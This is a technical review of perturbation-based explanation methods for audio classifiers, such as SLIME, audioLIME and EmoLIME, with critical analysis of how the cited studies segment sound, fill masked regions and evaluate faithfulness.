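A program that always answered "singing" would score 57.5%, because that is the proportion of singing in the test songs. Both shallow models do better, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they have learned something about voices or only something that tends to accompany voices.

### Four excerpts from one song

To explain a prediction of the tree or the forest, SLIME divides the excerpt into ten segments of 100 ms, numbered 0 to 9. It then makes 1,000 passes, each time silencing a random selection of segments, recomputing the 120 features and running the model. Finally, it picks three segments by forward selection, which adds one segment at a time based on how much it improves the fit, and fits a linear surrogate to those three.

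For feature extraction, Mishra and colleagues used audio frames with hard edges solely for the sake of the explanations. Audio programs usually fade each frame in and out, which would make the models less sensitive to segments near the edges of a frame. Anyone explaining an existing detector will probably have to work with faded frames.

The paper reports explanations for four excerpts, all of which both models correctly labelled as singing. The table lists the segments in order of influence.

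| Excerpt | Segments with singing | Tree: probability of singing | Tree: top three | Forest: probability of singing | Forest: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0–9 | 0.97 | 6, 7, 9 | 0.85 | 2, 0, 7 |
| 178 | 0–9 | 0.86 | 9, 8, 4 | 0.86 | 9, 6, 0 |
| 58 | 0–3 | 0.80 | 6, 5, 3 | 0.76 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 124 | 6–9 | 0.92 | 0, 4, 6 | 0.84 | 6, 9, 8 |

Excerpts 41 and 178 have singing throughout, so every segment contains a voice. Mishra and colleagues listened to the tree's segments and noticed that most also contained a strong instrumental onset, the sudden start of a note or beat. They suspected that the tree's predictions depended on these onsets. To check, they looked for excerpts in which the voice and instruments occur at different times, and found excerpts 58 and 124.

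In excerpts 58 and 124, only one of the tree's three segments contains singing, and the tree ranks a purely instrumental segment first. Two of the forest's three segments contain singing in excerpt 58, and all three do in excerpt 124. The forest ranks a singing segment first in both. The paper's abstract concludes from this that the tree "fails to generalise" despite its accuracy. The thesis says more cautiously that the tree may not generalize.

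The cautious wording is justified. All four excerpts come from one song, "Say Me Good Bye", and only two can be used to test whether an explanation distinguishes the voice from its accompaniment. When four of ten segments contain singing, two-thirds of random choices of three segments would include at most one of the four. The tree's result is therefore what one would expect if its explanations were unrelated to the position of the voice, which could be because the tree ignores the voice or because the explanations are noisy. The forest's result is harder to attribute to luck, since two random choices would score five or six hits out of six only about 2% of the time. Even this figure assumes that nobody picked the excerpts for their results, and the thesis describes them as carefully selected.

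A second problem is that the published table ranks segments by the size of their weights but omits the signs. Mishra and colleagues interpret the tree's segments as those it treats as containing singing, which is correct only if the weights are positive. If instrumental segment 6 had a large negative weight in excerpt 58, the tree would be treating instruments as evidence against singing, which the study counts as correct behaviour in the CNN.

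The tree may also be responding to loudness rather than to onsets. Mishra cites work by Lehner and colleagues that found that singing voice detectors give more false alarms as the music gets louder, partly because of features such as coefficient 0. A segment with a strong onset is likely to be loud, so silencing it lowers the excerpt's energy. A tree that relies on loudness would then lower its estimate, even if it did not respond to onsets themselves. Checking whether the tree's conditions for excerpts 58 and 124 involve coefficient 0 could help decide between these explanations. The study does not print the tree's paths, but each has at most eight conditions, so anyone with the trained model could check them.

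The ordinary test results support part of the suspicion about the tree, but the forest makes similar mistakes. The tree labels 42% of the excerpts without singing as singing, and the forest labels 40% that way despite its better-looking explanations. The forest also generalizes worse, if that means losing more accuracy between the training songs and new songs. Its accuracy drops from 91.6% to 76.3%, while the tree's drops from 78.7% to 71.4%. The two explanations add a specific hypothesis about the tree that a larger test could confirm or refute. Such a test could use a few hundred excerpts in which voice and instruments alternate, or it could add drum hits to instrumental passages and check whether the tree's probability of singing goes up.

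### The convolutional network

When voice and instruments sound together, as in excerpts 41 and 178, dividing the audio only by time cannot show which sounds in a segment mattered. For the CNN, Mishra and colleagues therefore divided the 1.6-second mel-spectrogram into 24 blocks, using six time steps and four frequency ranges. Each block covers about 270 ms and 20 of the 80 mel bands. They ran SLIME with 2,000 masks and reported the three blocks with the largest positive weights.

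The paper shows one explanation, again for an excerpt from "Say Me Good Bye". The excerpt has singing and accompaniment for the first 900 ms and accompaniment alone for the remaining 700. The network gives it a 0.96 probability of containing singing. Mishra and colleagues converted the three positive blocks back into sound and heard singing in all three. The three blocks with the most negative weights all came after the first second, where only instruments play.

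Four of the six time steps overlap the sung part of the excerpt, so three randomly chosen blocks would all fall there 28% of the time. Random choice would do this and also put the three negative blocks in the last two steps only about 1% of the time. The explanation is therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but it is a single chosen example and offers even less variety than the four excerpts for the tree and the forest.

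What counts as a good explanation is also less clear for the network. The tree and the forest classify the whole second, so singing in any segment justifies the label "singing". The network classifies only the middle frame, at about 0.8 seconds. A voice in the first 200 ms makes a voice at 0.8 seconds more likely, but a listener's annotation doesn't show how much weight it should get. Finding a voice in a highlighted block shows that the network could have used it, but the network may instead have used another sound in the same block and frequency range, such as the guitar.

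### Comparison with saliency maps

For the network, Mishra and colleagues could also compare their explanations with saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each cell of the spectrogram. A program computes such a map by working backwards from the output through the layers, multiplying derivatives until it has a gradient for every input value. Mishra and colleagues used a variant that suppresses negative values on the way back, and kept only cells whose normalized gradient exceeded 0.5. The comparison needs no annotations, so it can cover many more excerpts than a listener could check.

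The measure of agreement is the percentage of those cells that lie inside SLIME's three blocks:

$$\text{agreement} = 100 \cdot \frac{d_{\text{overlap}}}{d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{total}}$ is the number of cells in the thresholded map and $d_{\text{overlap}}$ is the number of those cells inside the blocks. If a map has 40 such cells and 25 lie in the blocks, the agreement is 62.5%, which is also the value Mishra and colleagues found for the example from "Say Me Good Bye".

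They repeated the comparison on 1,349 random excerpts from the test songs, in five batches. Agreement averaged 46.5%. The batch averages ranged from 44.5% to 48.3%, but single excerpts ranged from under 10% to 100%. The paper concludes that the two methods agree "in many cases".

SLIME's three blocks contain 46.5% of the cells on average, nearly four times the 12.5% expected from three blocks chosen at random out of 24. A score of 100% is not always possible. If the cells are spread evenly over six blocks, no three blocks can contain more than half of them. The study does not calculate the best possible score for each excerpt, which would have made the average easier to interpret.

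The measure is also one-sided, because it falls when highlighted cells lie outside the blocks but not when a block has only one highlighted cell. The figure would be different with five blocks instead of three, or with a stricter threshold for the gradients. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the comparison as an estimate for one group of settings.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that when the two methods disagree about an excerpt, the network may be strongly non-linear near that input, so SLIME's linear surrogate describes it badly. The study could have tested this reasonable guess using the surrogates' R² on the excerpts with low agreement, but it does not report R². Some of the disagreement may also be sampling error.

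Two explanations can also disagree when both are correct, because they may measure the effects of different changes. Suppose a detector receives two blocks, each of which contains enough evidence of singing by itself. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of evidence, both equal to 1 in the original, and let the output be $\min(1, a + b)$. Since $a + b = 2$, a tiny change in either block has no effect on the output, and both gradients are zero. Masking removes whole blocks. The output is 0 with both blocks removed and 1 in the other three cases, so a linear surrogate that weights all four masks equally gives each block a coefficient of 0.5.

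High agreement has a similar weakness, because both methods query the same network near the same input and could agree on a block that the network uses for a bad reason. The saliency comparison is therefore not equivalent to the hit counts for the tree and the forest, which rely on an independent annotation of where the voice is. It measures one imperfect explanation against another, and Mishra describes saliency maps as usually noisy.

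### What changed between the three systems

The study shows that the same procedure, LIME, can produce explanations for all three models. It does not allow a fair comparison of how well LIME works on each, because almost everything else changed along with the model.

| | Tree and forest | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 120 statistics of one second | 9,200 spectrogram values for 1.6 seconds |
| What the output refers to | The whole excerpt | The middle frame |
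| Components | 10 segments of time | 24 blocks of time and frequency |
| Possible masks | 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
| Masks drawn | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Where the mask is applied | To the recording, before feature extraction | To the spectrogram, after it |
| Distance in the proximity kernel | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Components reported | Three with the largest influence | Three with the largest positive weights |
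| Checks | Position of the voice in four excerpts | Listening to one excerpt, saliency maps for 1,349 |

The most important difference is the number of possible masks. Ten segments have 1,024 possible masks, so 24 runs beyond the 1,000 used would have been enough to cover each mask once and remove sampling error. Drawing 1,000 masks uniformly at random would repeat some and miss more than a third. For the network, 2,000 draws cover about one mask in 8,400. The difference in coverage comes from the choice of components, since the same network with ten segments of time would also have 1,024 masks.

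The position of the mask matters because zero has a different meaning in a recording than in the network's input. For the tree, SLIME silences part of the recording by setting it to zero, and the program then computes the MFCCs of the result. Each frame is as long as two segments, so silencing one segment usually affects two frames and, through them, many of the 120 statistics. For the network, SLIME writes the zeros directly into the blocks. These use a logarithmic scale, on which zero does not mean silence, and Mishra notes that it can make quiet passages louder. The explanations of the tree and the network therefore rest on different ways of removing part of the sound.

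The kernels differ too, and for the tree and the forest the kernel may have had very little effect. The thesis gives a width of 25 for the cosine distance, which is at most 1 between two masks. By the printed formula, even the most distant copy therefore has a weight of exp(−1/625), or 0.998. Unless the software rescales the distances first, the surrogate weights all masks almost equally and is hardly local.

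A cleaner experiment would give the tree, the forest and the network the same excerpts, mask the same ten segments of the recording itself, and compare the results with the same annotations. LIME permits this because the function it queries can include the feature extraction.

### Learned and hand-designed features for emotion in speech

A later study comes closer to such a comparison by keeping the type of classifier constant and changing the features. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das, 2025) presents EmoLIME, a version of LIME for programs that recognize emotion in a voice. The paper uses it to explain linear classifiers that take as input either ComParE, a large hand-designed set of acoustic measurements, or the internal values of wav2vec 2.0, a deep network pre-trained on speech.

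The study covers four emotional categories (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral) in three collections of acted speech: EMODB in German, and RAVDESS and IEMOCAP in English. Hjuler and colleagues trained six classifiers, one for each combination of features and collection. They divided the range from 0 to 8 kHz into eight equal bands and explained ten correctly classified utterances per emotion. Each explanation is a list of eight weights.

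Hjuler and colleagues used a Cramér test to check whether two groups of explanations could come from the same distribution. They found no significant difference in 8 of 12 comparisons between the two kinds of features on the same collection, but in only 9 of 24 comparisons between two collections with the same kind of features. They conclude that EmoLIME is more robust across models than across datasets.

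The detailed results are more mixed. Three of the four significant differences between features were on EMODB, and none were on RAVDESS. Explanations were barely more consistent across collections with learned features, where 5 of 12 cases showed no significant difference, than with hand-designed ones, where 4 of 12 did. With learned features, explanations for sadness did not differ significantly between any two collections, but those for neutral speech differed significantly between every pair.

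Ten lists of eight weights are a small sample, so the test can easily miss a real difference, and a result that is not significant doesn't show that two groups of explanations are alike. The comparisons are also unequal. Hjuler and colleagues compared features within the same speech collection and fixed the random seed so that the masks would match, but comparing collections changed the speakers, the recordings, the trained classifier and often the language. The classifiers for EMODB and RAVDESS were built the same way but are different models, so the larger differences between collections could reflect real differences in what the classifiers learned, which a good explanation method ought to reveal. The study does not test whether one trained classifier's explanations change when it is given speech from an unfamiliar collection.

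Agreement between models is not necessarily a good sign, because LIME is supposed to describe the model. If two classifiers rely on different properties of a voice, their explanations should differ, and the study does not establish which properties either classifier uses. Hjuler and colleagues report no accuracies for the classifiers, no number of masks and no test of faithfulness. Eight bands allow only 256 masks, so running all of them would at least eliminate sampling error.

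The paper compares its explanations with intuition instead of testing their faithfulness. For the learned features, low bands contributed most to anger and sadness, and higher bands got more weight in a happy German sentence. The paper relates this to the idea that low pitch accompanies negative emotions and high pitch happiness. But it also puts the pitch of a speaking voice between about 90 and 255 Hz, so low and high voices both have their pitch inside the first band, which runs from 0 to 1,000 Hz. The bands above it contain overtones and consonant noise, so their weights can't show whether a classifier responds to pitch.

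Annotations for singing voice detection mark where the voice is, but nobody can mark the frequency band in which an utterance is sad. *Beyond Saliency* (2025) similarly objects that when a saliency method for speech emotion highlights a region of a spectrogram, it doesn't show whether that region corresponds to a meaningful acoustic marker of the emotion. The paper proposes measuring the strength of acoustic cues that experts associate with each emotion inside the highlighted regions. For EmoLIME, if the lowest band had a large weight, this would mean measuring pitch and loudness in that band, then altering each in turn to see which one changes the prediction.

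## Dividing a sound into parts that can be removed

A local surrogate can give credit only to parts of the input that the analyst defined before running the network. For a table, the columns are an obvious choice. For a photograph, patches of similar pixels work fairly well, because a solid object hides whatever is behind it, so each pixel usually belongs to one object. Sounds rarely hide each other. When a singer and a guitarist perform together, their sound waves add up and a listener hears both.

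A single sound is also scattered over the spectrogram. A voice singing at 220 Hz has overtones at 440, 660 and 880 Hz, with gaps in between. A guitar playing the same note at the same time has energy at the same frequencies, so no outline on the spectrogram can contain the voice and leave out the guitar. In *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, Haunschmid and colleagues give these two reasons for not treating spectrograms as images.

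Segments can also be too short. If a program removes 100 ms from the middle of a half-second sung note, the voice remains audible on both sides, and the network's output may hardly change. All five segments of the note can then look unimportant, although the note as a whole decides the prediction. Segments of equal length are not equally relevant to the singing voice network, because it makes a prediction only for the middle frame.

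### The number of parts

Each extra part doubles the number of possible masks. The table shows how long running every mask would take at 0.12 seconds per mask, the speed of the 2016 explanation of Inception.

| Division of the sound | Parts | Possible masks | Time to run all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated instruments | 5 | 32 | 4 seconds |
| Segments of time | 10 | 1,024 | 2 minutes |
| Half-second windows of a ten-second clip | 20 | 1,048,576 | 35 hours |
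| Blocks of time and frequency | 24 | 16,777,216 | 23 days |
| Four instruments in ten segments each | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 4,200 years |
| Image-style patches | 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | Impossible |

A computer a hundred times as fast could handle only six more parts in the same time.

Using fewer parts makes the explanation less detailed, because each part contains more of the sound. Each part receives a single weight, so if a part contains a voice that supports the prediction and a guitar that counts against it, the weight shows only their net effect.

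### Segments of time

Time segments are the simplest option. An analyst can cut them from the recording itself, so they work for any model, whatever features it computes, and they are easy to play back. The analyst can also check them against annotations of when a sound occurs. Their main drawback is that they don't separate sounds that occur at the same time.

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) divided sounds into 100 ms segments and removed one, three or five neighbouring segments at a time to avoid relying on very short gaps. They then tested whether segments inside a known event received higher importance than segments outside it. For a network that detects the spoken word "little", the ranking was almost perfect with every explanation method they tried. For a network that counts kick drum hits, the ranking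 was worse until they treated only the first quarter of a second of each hit, which contains most of the energy, as the event. The best method then scored almost perfectly, which suggests that the network uses only part of the annotated event.

In speech, segments can follow the boundaries between phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) applied LIME to a phoneme recogniser, using recordings of 630 people speaking the same sentence, in which linguists had marked every phoneme. When they masked segments anywhere in the sentence, LIME ranked the phoneme's own segment among the top three in 62% of cases. Restricting the masks to a window around the phoneme raised the figure to 76%, because distant segments have little influence on a phoneme and masking them provides little information.

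Wu and colleagues then replaced the linguists' segments, which averaged 78 ms, with equal slices of 70 ms, and the figure rose to 96%. The scoring rule may account for some of this gain, because nearly 40% of the phonemes overlap more than one slice and a single high-ranking slice counts as a hit. The rule barely helps a random ranking, which scores 12% with slices and 9% with the linguists' segments. It could help a real explanation more, because one that is off by one phoneme may still pick a slice that straddles the boundary with the correct phoneme.

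### Frequency bands and rectangular blocks

Frequency bands can separate a bass from a cymbal, but not a voice from a guitar in the same range. Each band covers the same frequencies in every recording, so an analyst can compare its weight across recordings, as Hjuler and colleagues did with their eight bands. However, each band spans the whole excerpt, so its weight doesn't show when something happened.

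Rectangular blocks, like the 24 that SLIME used for the singing voice network, divide the spectrogram in both time and frequency. Their borders are arbitrary. If a drum hit falls on a border, the explanation splits its importance between two blocks, and shifting the grid slightly would change the explanation.

One remedy is to redraw the borders many times. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, studied how the outputs of three audio classifiers change under masking. They divided each spectrogram into 25 blocks, redrew the borders 300 times and used 32 masks for each layout, or 9,600 in total. Each small cell of the spectrogram then belongs to many different blocks, so its position in any one grid matters less. The explanation no longer has a fixed list of 25 weights, so the analyst has to average the results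 cell by cell.

### Patches that follow the energy

An image segmentation program can divide a spectrogram into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring cells with similar values. These patches can follow the outline of a note or a drum hit better than rectangles can.

Haunschmid, Chowdhury and Widmer (2019), in *Two-level Explanations in Music Emotion Recognition*, used superpixels to explain a network that predicts the emotion of a piece of music. The network first rates seven qualities that most listeners can hear, such as melodiousness and rhythmic complexity, and then computes eight emotion ratings as weighted sums of those qualities. The second step is transparent because a quality's effect on an emotion is its rating multiplied by its weight. To explain the first step, they ran LIME on about 300 superpixels. They used 50,000 masks rather than the software's default of 1,000 because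 results with many superpixels were unstable, and they reported 30 to 60 superpixels per explanation.

Haunschmid and colleagues demonstrate the method on one ten-second clip. The network rated the clip highest for energy, mainly because of a high rating for articulation (how detached the notes sound). They amplified the patches that supported this rating, turned the result back into sound and heard that the drums were responsible. They did not measure how accurate such explanations are. They chose the segmentation program because its patches looked the most reasonable.

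For speech recognition and translation, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, use patches to trace formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. They divide each spectrogram at three levels of detail, so neighbouring cells sometimes disappear together and sometimes separately. The number of patches $k$ depends on the length of the recording:

$$k = \min(\text{length}, \tau) \cdot \phi$$

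Here $\phi$ is the number of patches per second and $\tau$ is a maximum length in seconds. A fixed number of patches would give long recordings coarser explanations than short ones, and long recordings would need too many masks if there were no maximum. SPES scores each cell by averaging the change in the output over all the masks that removed that cell, without fitting a linear surrogate.

Patches follow energy rather than sources, so a voice and a guitar that share a frequency end up in the same patch. Patch outlines also differ between recordings, so there is no simple way to average patch weights over many recordings.

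### Separated instruments

audioLIME avoids cutting up the spectrogram. It uses a source separation program, which takes a finished recording and estimates its stems, the separate tracks for instruments or groups of instruments. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *audioLIME*, describe the following procedure.

1. Separate the recording into stems, for example vocals, drums, bass, piano and everything else.
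2. Choose masks that switch stems on and off.
3. For each mask, mix the stems it keeps. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) produces vocals and bass alone.
4. Convert each mix into the form the network needs, run the network and fit a linear surrogate to the outputs.
5. Play the stems with the largest positive weights.

Removing a stem leaves no gap in the sound, because the other instruments keep playing, and most masked copies still sound like music. An analyst can also divide each stem into time segments, but this requires many more masks.

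Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on two music taggers, networks that label a song with tags such as "rock" or "female vocalist". FCN takes a spectrogram of 29 seconds of audio, and SampleCNN takes 3.69 seconds of raw waveform. They used 100 songs, 20 for each of the five most common tags, and 16,384 masks per explanation. They then gave each tagger only the few highest-ranked components. Its top tag stayed the same more often with audioLIME's components than with SLIME's or with components chosen at random from those with positive weights.

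This comparison favours audioLIME because a vocal stem sounds like a recording that could exist, while a few blocks cut from a spectrogram do not. A tagger may therefore be more likely to keep its tag for the stem, even if the explanation is no better. The paper also overstates the limits of earlier methods when it claims that they could not explain a waveform network. SLIME's blocks need a spectrogram, but its time segments can be applied to the recording itself.

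Haunschmid and colleagues ran a better test in their longer paper, because they controlled what the networks learned. They trained networks to distinguish guitar from piano using mixes in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. On new mixes with the same pattern, the networks were 99.9% accurate. When the drums accompanied the piano instead, accuracy fell to 12.6%, so the networks were relying on the drums. audioLIME ranked the drums first in more than 99% of the "guitar" predictions on these reversed mixes. On ten untrained networks, the top-ranked instrument varied at random, as it should.

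The test shows that audioLIME can find an instrument that a network depends on almost completely. It shows less about networks that rely on several instruments, where the differences between weights are smaller.

### When the separator makes mistakes

A separator can leave traces of one instrument in another's stem, which can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose a network ignores guitars and outputs 0.9 whenever it detects any voice, even a faint one, and 0.1 otherwise. If the vocal and guitar stems are perfect, the vocals get a weight of 0.8 and the guitar gets 0.

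Now suppose a quarter of the voice leaks into the guitar stem. Because the guitar stem then contains a faint voice, the network's output is 0.9 with either stem alone or with both, and 0.1 with neither. A linear surrogate that weights all four masks equally gives each stem a coefficient of 0.4, and the Shapley values are also 0.4. The guitar stem gets as much credit as the vocal stem, although the guitar's own sound does not affect the network's output.

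Separators also add artifacts, which are sounds that the original recording doesn't contain. If the stems add up exactly to the original, the artifacts cancel in the full mix and become audible only when a stem is missing, and the network then responds to them. Adding the residual, the part of the recording that the separator did not assign to any stem, makes the full mix match the original but does not remove the artifacts.

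Researchers can measure the effect of such errors when the original studio tracks are available. In the guitar and piano test, explanations based on the original tracks and on two kinds of separator all identified the drums almost every time. Haunschmid and colleagues also examined a third tagger on six hip-hop songs, divided into 478 excerpts. Vocals contributed most to the "hip-hop" tag, and using the original tracks gave very similar results. These results are encouraging, but drums are easier to tell apart from pitched instruments than a piano is from a guitar, so leakage between similar instruments could matter more.

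Separators work for only a few types of source, and recordings with one source, such as a person coughing, can't be divided this way. Even perfect stems can show only which instrument mattered, not which of its properties did. In the hip-hop example, the tagger may have responded to the rhythm of the rapping, the tone of the voices or the way the engineers recorded them.

### From instruments to emotions

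*Tracing Back Music Emotion Predictions to Sound Sources and Intuitive Perceptual Qualities* (Chowdhury, Praher and Widmer, 2021) returned to the two-level emotion explanations and replaced the superpixels with five stems from audioLIME, because superpixels had no musical meaning of their own. The surrogates fitted well, with a median R² of 0.86 and an R² above 0.78 in three-quarters of cases.

Chowdhury and colleagues then used the method to investigate an error. A network trained on a collection with few hip-hop songs overestimated valence (how positive the emotion is), mainly for hip-hop. Of the seven audible qualities, rhythmic stability raised the predicted valence of these songs the most. Using audioLIME, they found that the vocals contributed heavily to the rhythmic stability ratings. They reasoned that the network had wrongly associated the strong rhythm of rapping with positive emotion,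 and predicted that a network trained on more hip-hop would rely less on rhythmic stability to estimate valence.

After they retrained the network with a second collection that contained more hip-hop, the relative effect of rhythmic stability did fall. The overestimates for hip-hop also shrank substantially, and predictions for other genres did not get worse. Extra hip-hop songs would probably have reduced the error whatever its cause, so the improvement alone is weak evidence. The fall in the effect of rhythmic stability is more specific evidence, but it concerns the second step of the network, which needs no surrogate. The study did not test the claim about vocals, for example by retraining on hip-hop instrumentals.

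### Words and lyrics

When a network also takes text as input, words are natural components. *MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) explains a network that classifies songs by genre and emotion from their audio and lyrics. It divides the audio into ten segments and separates each into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments, which gives 40 components. Each word of the lyrics is another component. Each mask covers both sounds and words, and one linear surrogate fitted to 5,000 masked copies gives weights for both.

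The network identified the genre of 57.3% of test songs from audio and lyrics together, compared with 53.8% from audio alone and 45.1% from lyrics alone. For emotion, adding lyrics to the audio raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%. Sotirou and colleagues averaged the weights from 128 songs and found that lyrics dominated the explanations for hip-hop, audio dominated those for punk, and neither dominated for pop. This matches the common view of these genres. The researchers report no measure of faithfulness and leave an evaluation with human listeners for future work.

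The comparison between words and sounds also depends on the size of the components, because larger components tend to get larger weights. Removing one word from the lyrics is a small change, while removing the vocals from a tenth of a 30-second clip silences three seconds of singing. The two kinds of component also overlap, because a word removed from the text can still be heard in the vocals. A linear surrogate has no term for interactions between audio and lyrics, although Sotirou and colleagues present the method as a way to reveal them.

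In speech, a component can be the stretch of audio in which someone says a word. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) uses these segments, but removing them can't reveal the effects of properties that belong to the whole recording, such as pitch, speaking rate and background noise. To measure the effect of pitch, the paper raises or lowers the pitch of the recording by several amounts and averages the change in the predicted probability.

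### Speech recognisers and audio-language models

A speech recogniser outputs text instead of one probability, so the analyst must first decide what to explain. *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) uses short frames as components and sorts the masked copies by how similar their transcripts are to the original. SPES explains each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. It masks the earlier tokens as well as the sound, because a modern recogniser uses both to predict each token. *Listening with Attention* (2026) argues that crude masking can break the continuity of speech, and that the highlighted regions may not match how the recogniser aligns sound with text.

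Another choice is whether to mask the sound before or after the network encodes it. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which studies speech recognisers that also use video of the speaker's lips, divides the encoded audio and video into pieces and computes each piece's Shapley value for each output token. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, mask the raw waveform instead. Encoded pieces can overlap in time, so information about a removed piece may remain in its neighbours.

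Morais and Fuentes studied audio-language models, which answer written questions about a recording. To balance the two inputs, they divided the audio into as many windows as the question had tokens. For a ten-second clip and a 100-token question, each window lasts about 100 ms, and a longer question makes the windows shorter. They warn that such windows may be too short to contain anything meaningful to a listener, and that the changing length makes experiments harder to compare.

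In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a fixed window of 500 ms, which divided each ten-second scene into 20 windows. They built the scenes from separate sound effects, so they knew when each event occurred, and asked five models whether events occurred, in what order, and how many there were. They counted an answer as grounded if the event in question received more credit per second than the clip as a whole. Between 67% and 73% of the models' wrong answers were grounded.

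For all answers, right and wrong, the figure was between 69% and 73%, so an explanation that points to the right sound is little evidence that the answer is correct. Each explanation used only 200 runs, though there are about a million possible masks, so Morais and colleagues draw conclusions from averages over thousands of questions and not from single explanations.

### Turning a masked spectrogram back into sound

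Stems are already recordings, but a masked spectrogram must be converted to sound before anyone can listen to it. The short-time Fourier transform used to make a spectrogram gives each cell a magnitude (the strength of a frequency) and a phase (the position of the wave in its cycle). The network's input usually contains only the magnitudes, and a mel-spectrogram also pools these into bands. In the guitar and piano test, 513 frequencies became 128 bands.

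The most reliable way to produce sound after masking is to keep the original transform, work out which of its frequencies belong to each masked block, apply the mask there and reverse the transform. García-Peguinho and colleagues mask the original transform and compute the network's input from the result, so the same masked copy could also be converted into sound. If only the mel-spectrogram is available, a program has to estimate the magnitudes that were pooled and the missing phases, and the result often sounds metallic or blurred.

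Even with the original phases, the conversion isn't exact. Successive frames overlap, so a spectrogram with a hole cut in it generally doesn't correspond to any possible sound. In the converted sound, some energy from neighbouring cells spreads into the hole, so the listener hears something slightly different from what the network received. Running the network on the converted sound shows whether the difference affects its output.

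### Convincing sounds and wrong explanations

How clear a stem sounds depends on the separator, not the network. Even an untrained network has a top-ranked stem for every song, and that stem sounds just as clear. The same caution applies to methods that train a decoder to turn a network's internal values into a listenable explanation, since a good decoder can make almost anything sound plausible.

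The audioLIME paper gives two plausible explanations. For a song tagged "female vocalist", the top components contained a woman singing, and for one tagged "rock", they contained drums and a distorted guitar. Haunschmid and colleagues conclude that the tagger has learned the correct concepts for these tags, but two songs are too few to support that conclusion. A tagger that responded to the echo often added to studio vocals, rather than to the singer's voice, would have produced the same explanation for the first song. To find out which of these the tagger responds to, an analyst could keep the vocal stem in the mix and change one property at a time, for example by removing the echo or substituting a male singer, and see which change makes the tag disappear.

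## Choosing what replaces a removed part

The singing voice network takes a grid of 9,200 numbers, and no cell can be empty. When an analyst removes one of ten time segments, about 920 cells need replacement values. The network processes these values like any others, so its output on a masked copy depends on both the kept sound and the replacement values.

The edges of removed segments also matter. The network's convolutional filters cover three by three cells, so a filter at the edge of a removed segment covers both kept and filled cells. It may respond to an abrupt change in level that occurs in neither the recording nor the fill. A copy that lacks five of its ten segments has five such edges on average.

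Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that a convolutional network needs an unbroken grid, so part of its input can't simply be left out. A decision tree is easier to handle because TreeSHAP can follow both branches at a split on a missing feature and average the results.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by three choices, one of which is how to remove features. Some methods insert a neutral value, some train a separate model for each set of features, and some, like interventional TreeSHAP, average the output over many replacements. For an audio network, averaging could mean filling each gap with passages from 100 other recordings in turn, which would take 100 times as long as using a single fill. The audio studies below use one fill per explanation.

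### Zero is not always silence

In a recording, a run of zeros is silent. But a network usually receives a logarithmic mel-spectrogram that a program has normalized, which means that it has subtracted an average and divided by the standard deviation:

$$x = \frac{\ell - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\ell$ is the level in a cell on the logarithmic scale, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the level in the training data. The result is zero when $\ell$ equals $\mu$, so writing zero into a cell sets it to the average level. The table shows this for an invented frequency band with an average of −40 decibels and a standard deviation of 15.

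| Moment | Level | Normalized value | Effect of writing zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-silent gap | −85 dB | −3 | 45 dB louder |
| Average passage | −40 dB | 0 | None |
| Loud passage | −25 dB | 1 | 15 dB quieter |

Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, also note that their spectrograms have a mean of zero, so setting a masked value to zero sets it to the mean. If the program normalizes each frequency band separately, a block of zeros corresponds to steady noise with roughly the average spectrum of the training songs. If it uses one average for all bands, the noise is equally strong in every band. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021), in *AST*, normalize this second way, with a single average for the dataset.

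Two studies can use the same name for different fills. For their "zero" fill, García-Peguinho and colleagues write zeros into the original transform, before the mel step, which produces real silence, while the 2020 study by Mishra and colleagues writes them into the normalized mel-spectrogram. For the "mean" fill, the 2020 study uses one average for the whole excerpt, while García-Peguinho and colleagues compute a separate average for each frequency, which preserves much more of the original sound.

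### Five fills for the singing voice network

Mishra and colleagues wanted to know whether SLIME's explanations depend on the fill. They tried five:

- zero
- the lowest value in the dataset
- the lowest value in the excerpt
- the average value of the excerpt
- random noise, normalized like the network's input

They meant the first three to be almost silent and the other two to have no distinctive features. They began with eight excerpts from Jamendo and the popular music collection RWC, and divided each into ten time segments or ten frequency bands. The table shows the three most influential components for three of the excerpts, with each excerpt's components numbered from 0 to 9.

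| Fill | Jamendo, time segments | RWC, time segments | RWC, frequency bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 4, 3 | 5, 1, 8 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Dataset minimum | 4, 7, 2 | 2, 5, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Excerpt minimum | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 6 |
| Excerpt average | 5, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Noise | 1, 8, 2 | 6, 7, 9 | 5, 7, 1 |

The network predicts singing in each of these excerpts with at least 87% confidence. For the two excerpts divided by time, no segment appears in the explanation under all five fills. For the one divided by frequency, band 1 appears under all five, and filling with zero gives the same explanation as filling with the excerpt average.

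Over the eight excerpts, the explanations made by replacing removed components with zero share an average of 1.6 components with those made using the excerpt average. They share 0.9 with those made using the dataset minimum, 0.8 with the excerpt minimum and 0.6 with noise. These last three overlaps are no better than chance, since two random choices of three components from ten share 0.9 on average.

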